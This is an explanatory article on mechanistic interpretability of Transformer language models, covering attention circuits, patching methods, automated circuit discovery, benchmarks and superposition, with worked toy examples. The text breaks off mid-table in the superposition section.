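# Interpreting Transformer models through sparse features and circuits

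## What the research programme tries to explain

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to explain, in terms a person can follow, how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Most of its work now concerns the Transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all large language models. Developers choose a Transformer's layout and training process, but training sets the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine what the model does, so nobody writes down the procedures those weights carry out. Chris Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares the weights to a compiled program, which a machine can run but a person must reverse engineer to understand.

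Safety was an early motive. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) observed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that developers and users were still discovering capabilities, some of them harmful, years after a model's training. They hoped that reverse engineering could explain such problems and perhaps anticipate those of future models. Olah (2023) went further in *Interpretability Dreams* and wanted to support claims such as "a model will never lie". Tests on sample inputs cannot establish such a claim, but an investigator with a complete list of a model's features might at least be able to check them one by one. Olah called this a speculative "north star" with a significant chance of not working, and gave curiosity as a second motive. The leading laboratories have since moved away from complete reverse engineering.

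Other researchers have more practical goals. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists monitoring, control, prediction and scientific knowledge. For example, a network that predicts protein structures better than any human-made tool presumably represents something about proteins that people do not yet know. The paper also sets a practical standard for understanding, which is that someone who knows a network's mechanisms should be able to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or use the knowledge in some other way.

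### From tokens to a prediction

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for instance, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a browser tool for looking inside such models. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a vector with hundreds of entries in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to.

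The layers come in pairs, an attention layer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, and GPT-3 has 96 such pairs. After the last pair, a matrix called the unembedding turns the final vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The model makes a prediction at every position in the text, but only the last prediction is needed to continue it. To write a second token, the program appends the first to the input and runs the model again.

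Attention layers move information between positions. Each contains several attention heads working in parallel, and a head at position *i* can draw on position *i* and on earlier ones, never on later ones. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, with *x* for the residual stream as a row vector, a head adds this to the stream at position *i*:

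$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\; x_j W_V W_O$$

The attention weights $a_{i,j}$ are positive and sum to one. They come from a separate calculation:

$$a_{i,j} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(x_i W_Q)(x_j W_K)^{\mathsf T}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

Here $d_h$ is the size of the head's internal vectors. The current position supplies a "query", $x_i W_Q$, and each available position supplies a "key", $x_j W_K$. A close match between query and key produces a large weight. So the query and key matrices (the QK circuit) determine which positions the head attends to, and the value and output matrices (the OV circuit) determine what it copies from them.

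Elhage and colleagues studied a one-layer model that had learned the phrases "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". If a single head handles both, its QK circuit directs attention from "in" and from "at" back to "keep", and its OV circuit then raises the scores of both "mind" and "bay". Because the two circuits work separately, the head also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Such errors were common in the models they examined. The errors look baffling from the outputs alone but follow directly from the weights.

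An MLP layer processes each position separately. It typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Each neuron takes the dot product of the stream and its input weights, then applies a non-linear function that suppresses negative values. The result is a single number, the neuron's activation. The neuron then adds a fixed output vector to the stream, scaled by this activation.

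### The residual stream as a sum

Attention heads and neurons change the residual stream only by adding to it, so the final vector is the embedding plus everything they add. Because the unembedding is a linear map, the logits are also a sum of separate contributions from the embedding and each head and neuron.

Suppose a toy model with a two-dimensional residual stream is completing "The Colosseum is in the city of". The model has one attention head, followed by one neuron. The unembedding vector is (2, 1) for "Rome" and (1, 2) for "Paris". A component's push on a token is the dot product of the vector it adds to the residual stream and the token's unembedding vector, which is calculated by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results.

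| Component | Adds to the stream | Push on "Rome" | Push on "Paris" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of "of" | (1, 1) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Attention head | (3, 0) | 6 | 3 | +3 |
| MLP neuron | (0, 2) | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| Total | (4, 3) | 11 | 10 | +1 |

"Rome" wins by one point, which the softmax turns into a probability of about 73% if these are the only two tokens. The table also shows that the head increases this lead and the neuron reduces it. Ferrando and colleagues call this calculation direct logit attribution. It is slightly more complicated in real models, which rescale the stream before each layer reads it and usually once more before the unembedding. One can still split the sum into each component's contribution by holding the scaling factor fixed at its value for that input.

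A cruder relative of this method, the logit lens, skips the remaining layers and applies the unembedding to the whole stream partway through the model. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, applying it to the state at the word "Tower" after layer 20 ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. This is evidence that the information is present at that point, but it does not establish that later layers use it.

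### Features and circuits

Splitting a network's output among its components is of little use if the components mean nothing. The programme therefore works on the assumption that a network's activity splits into meaningful features, and that these features connect through the weights to form circuits, which are subsets of the network that carry out recognisable computations.

The ideas of features and circuits come from work on images. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, then at OpenAI, studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They proposed that features are the basic units of neural networks and correspond to directions in the space of a layer's activations, often to single neurons. They also proposed universality, the claim that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They called these claims speculative and offered only anecdotal evidence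 for universality, such as curve detectors appearing in several image models.

Curve detectors were also their best case for the first two claims. Certain neurons in an early layer responded to curved edges at particular angles. The team checked this with photographs, artificial curves and rotated images, then looked at the weights. Between an early curve detector and a later one for the same angle, the positive weights lay along a curve, so the later neuron was adding up short pieces of the shape it detected. The researchers could also set the weights by hand and get a neuron that behaved much like the original. This is unusually strong evidence, but curves are easier to study than most features because researchers can draw as many test images as they like. Olah and colleagues admitted that some of the same checks took far more effort for a neuron that responded to dog heads. They also found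 polysemantic neurons, including one that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and suggested that networks overlap features to save space, which they named superposition.

Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, credits Olah as one of the first to attempt a systematic programme of this sort, when the conventional view was that neural networks were inscrutable. Amodei is not a neutral source, because he worked with Olah and co-wrote the 2021 paper that extended the approach to language models.

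"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits", by Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, needed a different method from the earlier work on image networks. Image networks like InceptionV1 have no attention heads, and a Transformer's residual stream has no natural set of units to inspect, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the matrices that read and write it, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The researchers began with toy models of at most two layers, with attention but no MLPs. When the attention weights are held fixed, such a model is a linear function of its input tokens, so they could multiply out its matrices to see how each path from input to output affected the logits. This approach left out the MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of a standard Transformer's parameters, and the researchers reported little success in understanding them. In language models,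 the assumption about circuits therefore had much more early support than the assumption about features.

### Ablation and activation patching

Reading weights and activations suggests what a component does. To test the suggestion, researchers change the component and run the model again.

Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or replacing it with its average over many inputs. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider the average slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning for most activations.

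Suppose the neuron's activation in the toy model above is half the first entry of the stream. With the head in place, that entry is 4, so the activation is 2. Zeroing out the head reduces the entry to 1 and the activation to 0.5, which makes the final vector (1, 1.5). "Rome" then scores 3.5 and "Paris" 4, so the model's answer changes. The head's direct push was worth 3 points, but Rome's lead drops by only 1.5, because the neuron that lowered Rome's lead depended on the head's output and weakened too. Ablation measures the total effect, including everything that happens downstream.

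Heimersheim and Nanda describe "backup" heads in real models, which become active when another head is disrupted. They cite a measurement in which this compensation restored about 70% of the lost effect. Ablating an important component can therefore make it look minor.

Activation patching replaces a component's activation with the one it had on a different input. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate it with two similar prompts. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the first prompt and saves its activations, runs the second to record its normal answer, and then runs the second again with one saved activation pasted in. In their demonstration, pasting the layer-20 state from "Tower" into the same layer of the Colosseum run changed the answer from "Rome" to "Paris".

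Ablating part of the Colosseum run could disrupt anything the model uses there, whether the language, the landmark, or the fact that the sentence calls for a place. Patching isolates whatever differs between the two prompts, so the choice of prompts determines what it can reveal. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that swapping in activations from "Il Colosseo è dentro" would locate where the model handles the language, while those from "The Louvre is in" would locate where it handles the landmark.

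The direction of patching also matters. Copying an activation from a run that gives the right answer into one that does not tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying in the opposite direction tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can give different results. If the behaviour needs both activations A and B, restoring only one does not bring it back, but breaking either one damages it. If either A or B is enough, breaking only one has no effect, and an experimenter who ran only that test would wrongly dismiss both.

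Patching one place at a time has a more general limitation, which *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) quantifies for an idealised case. A cubic function of two activations has ten terms, and single patches cannot detect the three (30%) that multiply the two activations together. With five activations, the undetectable share is 71.4%.

### Bottom-up and top-down work

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, divide interpretation into two stages: finding the part of the network that drives a behaviour, and describing what that part does as an algorithm. Bottom-up work follows this order, while top-down work starts with a candidate algorithm and looks for it in the network.

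Olah's group chose to work bottom-up because top-down searches can succeed for the wrong reason. Someone who expects an image model to contain a dog-head detector might train a simple classifier on one layer's activations to find it. Olah explains that the classifier may work very well even if the layer has only detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, because together these predict a dog's head accurately. The algorithm a researcher guesses may also be very different from the one the model uses. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small Transformer that learned to do modular addition using Fourier transforms, whereas a person would carry digits.

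Researchers who start from a model's parts still make assumptions, however. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) note in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* that researchers choose which components to examine, at what level of detail and on which behaviours, and usually hope, without any guarantee, that results from small models will carry over to large ones. They compare this approach to efforts to map every connection in the brain, which critics say "overpromised and underdelivered", partly because brain circuits seldom match cognitive functions one to one.

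In practice, each approach is weak where the other is strong. Sun and Toneva observe that software can automate much of the search for a circuit, but explaining what the circuit computes still takes a lot of manual work. In the other approach, checking a proposed algorithm against a network can be rigorous, but coming up with the algorithm is guesswork, and it is unclear how anyone would write one down for a task as broad as predicting the next word. Sun and Toneva also cite a result that applies to both approaches. Méloux and colleagues found in 2025 that the same circuit can fit several algorithms and the same algorithm can fit several circuits.

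## Circuits made of attention heads and layers

The simplest circuits are made of a Transformer's attention heads and MLP layers, and the best-known example uses only two heads. These components are already part of the model, so researchers can ablate or patch them directly without having to discover them first.

### Induction heads

An induction head continues patterns that have already appeared in the text by raising the score of token B after the sequence "A B … A". In the text "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", for example, A is "Durs" and B is "ley". Elhage and colleagues first described such heads in their two-layer models. An induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer.

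1. At "ley", the previous-token head attends one position back, to "Durs", and adds information about that token to the residual stream at "ley".
2. At the second "Durs", the induction head forms a query from the current token. It computes its keys from the residual stream, and the key at "ley" now carries a trace of "Durs". The match is therefore strongest at "ley", and the head attends there.
3. The induction head's OV circuit copies the token it attends to, which raises the logit of "ley".

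The procedure works for any A and B, so it is more general than a memorised table of common phrases. It needs at least two layers, because in an ordinary one-layer model the key at "ley" contains nothing about the token before it.

This mechanism is much harder to trace through the weights of large models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and its output must raise that token's logit (copying).

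"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" examines whether induction heads explain in-context learning, which it defines as predicting tokens late in a text better than early ones. It measures this as the difference in loss between the 500th token and the 50th, where loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. In models with more than one layer, this gap grew abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, from under 0.15 to roughly 0.4. A gap of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position. Induction heads formed during the same period of training. One-layer models showed no such jump and did not form induction heads.

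The change was visible in individual predictions. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, models got better at finishing "Dursleys" once the name had appeared. But they got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", as an induction head would, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Two changes that happen together may share a cause, so the team also intervened on the models. They altered the architecture so that each head could blend a position's key with the key of the position before it, which removes the need for a previous-token head. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier. In small attention-only models, ablating the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. The team did not ablate heads in their full-scale models, and they acknowledged that the sudden change might mark the point where a model learns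 to combine layers in general, and that induction heads might be only one result of this.

Later ablations extend the causal evidence to somewhat larger models, though on a synthetic task. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), zeroing the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance at predicting made-up token sequences. A model with 3 billion parameters got much worse but stayed above chance. Ablating the same number of randomly chosen other heads had little effect. Induction heads clearly matter for this kind of pattern completion, but the evidence that they account for most in-context learning in large models is still mainly correlational.

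### A circuit for indirect objects

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied a longer chain of heads in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. The task was to complete prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the wrong answer is "John", the subject. GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 generated sentences, with an average lead of 3.56 logits. A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other.

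The team worked backwards from the output with a technique they named path patching. Activation patching measures a head's total effect, whereas path patching isolates its direct effect on a chosen receiver, such as the logits or another head's query. The experimenter runs the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, then gives the receiver the input it would have got if that head alone had processed the altered names and all other heads had kept their original outputs. If this sharply reduces the logit of "Mary" relative to that of "John", the connection matters.

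The first search found the heads that write directly to the logits. The next search found the heads that feed those heads' queries, and so on back to the early layers. The result was a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token Heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next token, "went" |
| Duplicate Token Heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and record its position |
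| Induction Heads | 4 | At the second "John", attend to "went" and also signal the repetition |
| S-Inhibition Heads | 4 | At the final "to", read that signal and steer the Name Movers away from "John" |
| Name Mover Heads | 3 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative Name Mover Heads | 2 | Attend to names in the same way but lower their logits |
| Backup Name Mover Heads | 8 | Take over much of the copying if the Name Movers are ablated |

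The evidence is strongest near the output. To test whether the Name Movers really copy names, the team passed the residual stream at a name's position through each head's OV matrix and then through the unembedding. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time for the Name Movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The S-Inhibition Heads send separate signals for which name and which position to avoid. The team separated their effects by replacing these heads' outputs with their outputs on altered sentences. Reversing the position signal while keeping the name signal intact changed the average lead from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model preferred "John". With an unrelated name signal and the correct position signal, the lead fell only to 2.45. The model therefore relies mostly on the position signal, which indicates where the repeated name first appeared.

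The account of the early heads is less certain. Wang and colleagues lacked time for some of the checks they wanted to make on the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads, and they did not explain how the Induction Heads produce a position signal. They tested the MLP layers only briefly and left a closer study for later.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

A plausible explanation of 26 heads could still be wrong or incomplete, so the team proposed three numerical tests. Let $M$ be the whole model and $C$ the circuit. $F(C)$ is the average lead of the right name over the wrong one when every head outside $C$ is ablated, which here means replacing the head's activation with its average on sentences with three unrelated names. The symbol $\setminus$ means "without".

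**Faithfulness** asks whether the circuit performs like the model, so this gap should be small:

$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

The gap was 0.46, which means that the circuit kept 87% of the model's lead of 3.56.

Faithfulness cannot reveal a missing duplicate. If a model contains two identical mechanisms and either can do the job, a circuit with only one of them passes. **Completeness** therefore requires the circuit and the model to stay alike when the same heads $K$ are removed from both. For every subset $K$ of $C$, this should be small:

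$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

In the example with two mechanisms, removing the one that the circuit contains leaves the circuit unable to do the task, while the model still can. There are far too many subsets of heads to test them all. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads produced a small gap between the circuit and the model, but a search for bad cases found subsets with gaps of up to 3.09, nearly the model's entire lead. These subsets mixed heads from several classes, and the team could not identify what the circuit was missing.

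**Minimality** asks whether each head $v$ earns its place. There should be some set $K$ of other heads whose removal makes $v$ matter, so that this is large:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

For example, the circuit's lead was 0.24 without any of the four S-Inhibition Heads and 1.01 with one of them restored. The restored head therefore scored 0.77, or 22% of the model's lead. Every head scored at least 1% of the model's lead, though two Backup Name Movers barely did.

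A circuit can be faithful without being complete. Wang and colleagues built a smaller circuit from 13 of the 26 heads, leaving out the negative and backup heads. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, but it failed the completeness test even on random subsets.

If GPT-2 small finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, as the circuit implies, then repeating the other name as well should cause errors. The team inserted "Mary had a good day" before the last sentence, and the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the team mentioned John again instead, the error rate was 0.4%. The circuit therefore led to a correct prediction, although the team conceded that someone could have thought of this way to cause errors without it. According to Sun and Toneva, later work found the same circuit in GPT-2 medium and a different one in the Pythia family of models.

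### Testing one edge at a time

Finding this circuit took a lot of manual patching. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery). A person still chooses the behaviour, the prompts and how finely to divide the model, and explains the circuit afterwards.

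ACDC searches for edges, the connections between parts of the model. The residual stream is a sum of the parts' outputs, so an experimenter can change one part's output for a single later part and leave it unchanged for the others. GPT-2 small has about 33,000 such edges if each head's query, key and value inputs are counted separately.

The algorithm starts at the output and works back. At each part it takes the incoming edges in turn and replaces what the edge carries with its value on a corrupted prompt, such as one with different names. It then compares the next-token probabilities with those of the full model, using the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero when they match. If $G$ is the full model and $H$ is what remains of the graph, ACDC deletes the edge permanently when

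$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{without the edge}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

A higher threshold $\tau$ gives a smaller circuit.

One early test of ACDC used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small continues with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. On the indirect-object task, it kept nine heads, all from Wang and colleagues' circuit. It missed the Negative Name Movers, which hurt performance on the task, because a search for helpful parts tends to discard such heads. With a much lower threshold, ACDC recovered them, along with many heads that nobody had documented.

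ACDC's results also depended heavily on the metric it used. Conmy and colleagues scored the search by how well it ranked edges from the hand-made circuit above other edges, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On the indirect-object task, ACDC scored 0.87 when it used KL divergence but 0.59 when it used the difference in logits between the two names. They also noted that the hand-made circuits are an imperfect standard, because the people who drew them probably included some unnecessary edges and missed some important ones.

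### The gradient shortcut

ACDC needs a new run of the model for every edge it tests, which is slow in GPT-2 small and impractical in a model with millions of edges. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. Let $L$ be the quantity of interest, such as the lead of one name over another, and let $e$ be what an edge carries. The effect of patching the edge is roughly the change in $e$ multiplied by the slope of $L$:

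$$L(e_{\text{corrupted}}) - L(e_{\text{clean}}) \approx (e_{\text{corrupted}} - e_{\text{clean}})^{\mathsf T}\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial e}\bigg|_{e_{\text{clean}}}$$

Running the model once on each prompt gives both values of $e$ for every edge, and a single backward pass, the calculation used to find gradients in training, gives all the slopes. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) ranked edges by the size of the estimate and kept the top ones.

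The toy model from the previous section shows how the shortcut can fail. Its attention head added 3 to the first entry of the residual stream, and ablating the head cut Rome's lead over Paris by 1.5 points. Each unit the head adds raises the lead by 1 directly and lowers it by a half through the neuron, so the slope is a half. Multiplying that slope by 3 gives 1.5, the same as the ablation result.

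Suppose instead that the neuron's activation is the amount by which the first entry exceeds 2. On the original prompt, the entry is still 4, the activation is still 2, and Rome still leads by 1. But each extra unit from the head now adds 1 to Rome's lead directly and subtracts 1 through the neuron. The slope is zero, so the estimated effect of the head is zero. Yet ablating the head lowers the entry to 1, switches off the neuron and reduces Rome's lead from 1 to 0.

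In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found two kinds of failure that make attribution patching overlook important parts of a model, and proposed a corrected version. Attribution patching can also overestimate effects. In a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that the estimated effects were only weakly related to the true effects ($R^2 = 0.27$) and about twice as large.

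A common remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slope at several points between the clean and corrupted values. In the modified toy model, the slope is 0 for the first two units removed and 1 for the third. The average slope is one third, so the estimated loss from removing all three units is 1 point, which is correct. This method requires a few more passes through the model.

### Edge pruning as an optimisation

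Both methods judge edges one at a time, although the effect of cutting an edge can depend on which others have gone. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, search for the whole set together. They give the edge from part $j$ to part $i$ an adjustable mask $z_{ji}$ between 0 and 1. If $y_j$ is the output of part $j$ on the clean prompt and $\tilde y_j$ its output on the corrupted one, part $i$ computes

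$$y_i = f_i\!\left(\sum_{j} \big[\, z_{ji}\, y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\, \tilde y_j \,\big]\right)$$

where the sum runs over all earlier parts. A mask of 1 keeps the edge and a mask of 0 replaces its contribution with the corrupted one. The model's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts the masks to keep the KL divergence from the full model low, under pressure to remove a target share of the edges. Rounding each mask to 0 or 1 then gives the circuit.

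Bhaskar and colleagues compared the three methods on indirect-object sentences from 30 templates. They used one GPU and kept about 3.4% of GPT-2 small's edges each time.

| Method | KL divergence, 200 examples | Time | KL divergence, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | not run | – |
| Edge attribution patching | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

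Choosing at random between the two names would give about 0.69, so at this size only edge pruning found a useful circuit. ACDC had earlier succeeded on sentences built from a single template.

These figures seem to contradict Syed and colleagues' conclusion that attribution patching beats ACDC, but the two papers measured different things. Syed and colleagues counted how many edges of the hand-made circuits each method recovered, while Bhaskar and colleagues checked whether the circuits reproduced the model's output. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) reports an attribution-patching circuit for the indirect-object task that included at least 90% of the heads and layers in the hand-made circuit but had a faithfulness of 0%. One missing edge can break a circuit that otherwise looks right, so checking whether it reproduces the output is the better test.

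Edge pruning also works on larger models. Bhaskar and colleagues applied it to CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.9 million edges, on a task of evaluating expressions such as "(not False) and False". With worked examples in the prompt, a circuit of 1,464 edges (0.04% of the total) answered 87.25% of the questions correctly, compared with 89.25% for the full model. The search used 32 high-end GPUs. The circuit was still too large to explain by hand, and the researchers examined only a small region of it.

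### A common benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, set up the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare methods on the same terms. It covers indirect objects, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, in models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. The benchmark defines faithfulness as a ratio rather than a gap:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

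Here $m$ is the difference in logits between two competing answers, and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. A circuit scores 0 if it performs the same as the fully ablated model and 1 if it matches the full model. It can score above 1, for instance by leaving out parts that hurt performance.

Any method can look good at a conveniently chosen circuit size, so the benchmark tests circuits containing from 0.1% to 100% of the edges. One of its two summary scores is the average distance between $f$ and 1 across this range, so lower is better. The other is higher when the circuit performs better, whether or not it also reproduces the model's harmful parts. The table gives some of the distance scores.

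| Method | GPT-2 small, indirect objects | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, indirect objects | Llama-3.1 8B, hard science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | too costly |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients (on inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Learned masks | 0.03 | 0.03 | too costly |

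Integrated gradients did best on average across the benchmark, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) still cites that result. The benchmark's original comparison did not include ACDC or edge pruning. It did include a learned-mask method related to edge pruning, which did about as well as integrated gradients on the indirect-object task but used more memory.

Exact patching did surprisingly badly on Qwen, given that the other methods in the table are partly attempts to approximate it. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for it because it was so slow, but they also pointed to a deeper problem, which is that the effects of cutting edges one at a time don't necessarily predict the effect of cutting many together.

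The distance score gives little weight to the performance of small circuits, which are the ones people hope to read. A method would score about 0.05 if its circuits failed completely below 5% of the edges and matched the model from there on. This helps explain why attribution patching can do well on this score and so poorly in Bhaskar and colleagues' test, which kept only 3.4% of the edges.

Researchers are still working on how to search for circuits. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction to the gradient estimate, and *MechRL* (2026) trains a single pruning policy by reinforcement learning. In GPT-2 small, that policy found circuits for twelve behaviours and worked on another it had not seen in training. Scores remain sensitive to how components are ablated, and *CircuitKIT* (2026) notes that this choice can reverse the ranking of search methods.

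### Narrow tasks and heads with several jobs

All these methods need a narrow task, and the corrupted prompts are part of its definition. Mueller and colleagues point out that if the corrupted version of a sentence replaces one name with a random name, the circuit is for preferring the right name to a random one, which is a different task from naming the indirect object. Sun and Toneva warn that searching for the circuit for a task as broad as general next-word prediction may return the whole model.

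A head's label describes only what it does on the prompts that researchers studied. Two of the four Induction Heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit pass the "induction" test on random tokens, where they help predict the next token. On the indirect-object task, they supply a position signal to other heads. Most of the Name Movers, including the backup and negative ones, also affect predictions on repeated random tokens, even though those sequences contain no names.

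Sometimes one head performs two functions on the same prompt. In the small model that completes Python documentation, earlier researchers found a head that does different things at different token positions. Conmy and colleagues treated the head as a single unit across all positions to save time, so ACDC could not separate the two functions. Splitting the head by position would help here, but not when a head does two things at the same position.

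MLP layers are harder still to analyze, because each contains thousands of neurons. In GPT-2 small, ablating any single MLP layer after the first left performance on the indirect-object task mostly intact, but ablating all of them together made the model assign a higher probability to the wrong name. The later MLP layers evidently contribute something that the 26 heads depend on, but a graph with one node per layer can't show what it is.

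## Why features may not line up with neurons

An MLP layer applies its non-linear function to each neuron separately, so neurons are an obvious way to divide the layer. But many neurons are polysemantic, like the image-model neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Such a neuron's activation does not show which of the things it responds to is present, and ablating the neuron disturbs the model's processing of all of them.

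Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, developed the superposition hypothesis, which Olah's group had suggested earlier. Under this hypothesis, a network with more useful features than neurons can still represent them by giving each feature a direction that runs across several neurons, so that each neuron takes part in several features. The hypothesis remains in dispute, and Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) argues that researchers misread the early evidence for it.

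### The linear representation hypothesis

Superposition depends on a more basic claim about how activations encode features. In some word embeddings, taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen", as if gender had a direction of its own. The linear representation hypothesis generalises this. Let $f(x)$ be a layer's activation vector on text $x$, with $d$ entries, and let $z_i(x)$ be the value of feature $i$, such as how positive the text is. Then

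$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i(x)\, a_i$$

where each $a_i$ is a fixed vector. The values $z_i$ may depend on the text in complicated, non-linear ways, and only the step from feature values to activations has to be linear. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) also requires that no value is negative and that only a limited number are non-zero on any one text.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish this from a second claim, that a dot product with some vector $b_i$ is enough to read feature $i$ back. This matters because attention heads and neurons begin by taking dot products, so they can use such a feature in one step. If $b_i \cdot a_i = 1$, the reading is

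$$b_i \cdot f(x) = z_i(x) + \sum_{j \ne i} z_j(x)\,(b_i \cdot a_j)$$

The second term is interference, the amount by which other active features distort the reading.

The linear representation hypothesis is hard to test without saying which features it covers. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which every feature a network uses has a direction, from a weak one, in which some do. The strong version has counterexamples, and the weak one is very difficult to refute. The survey also describes a small model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes, simple classifiers that read activations with dot products, could distinguish black pieces from white with only 62–75% accuracy. When researchers instead used probes to identify whether a piece belonged to the player about to move, accuracy rose to 99%. A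 failed search may therefore mean only that the researcher looked for the wrong feature.

### Five features in two dimensions

To find out whether training produces superposition, Elhage and colleagues built a model whose features they knew in advance. Its input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, one per feature. Each is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The model compresses the list to $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and tries to rebuild it:

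$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\mathsf T}Wx + b)$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction for feature $i$. Multiplying by $W^{\mathsf T}$ estimates each feature's value by taking the dot product with its direction, $b$ is an adjustable offset, and the ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared error $(x_i - x'_i)^2$ multiplied by the feature's importance $I_i$, so errors on important features count more.

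Without the ReLU, the model keeps the $m$ most important features and drops the rest, however sparse they are. Its loss then behaves like

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1 - \|W_i\|^2)^2 + \sum_{i \ne j} I_j\,(W_j \cdot W_i)^2$$

The first sum falls as the model stores more features, and the second rises with every overlap between them. In a linear model, storing an extra feature that overlaps with others never lowers the first sum enough to offset the rise in the second.

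With the ReLU, the number of features the model stores depends on how sparse they are. In one experiment, the model had two dimensions in which to represent five features of different importance. When all the features were always active, it stored the two most important at right angles. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was zero 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

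With equally important features, each active 5% of the time, the pentagon is regular. Suppose its directions are unit vectors 72° apart. The interference between two neighbours is their dot product, cos 72° ≈ 0.31. For two features that are not neighbours it is cos 144° ≈ −0.81. If feature 1 has the value 1 and the others are zero, the model computes the following (with $b$ set to zero):

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
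|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ReLU | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
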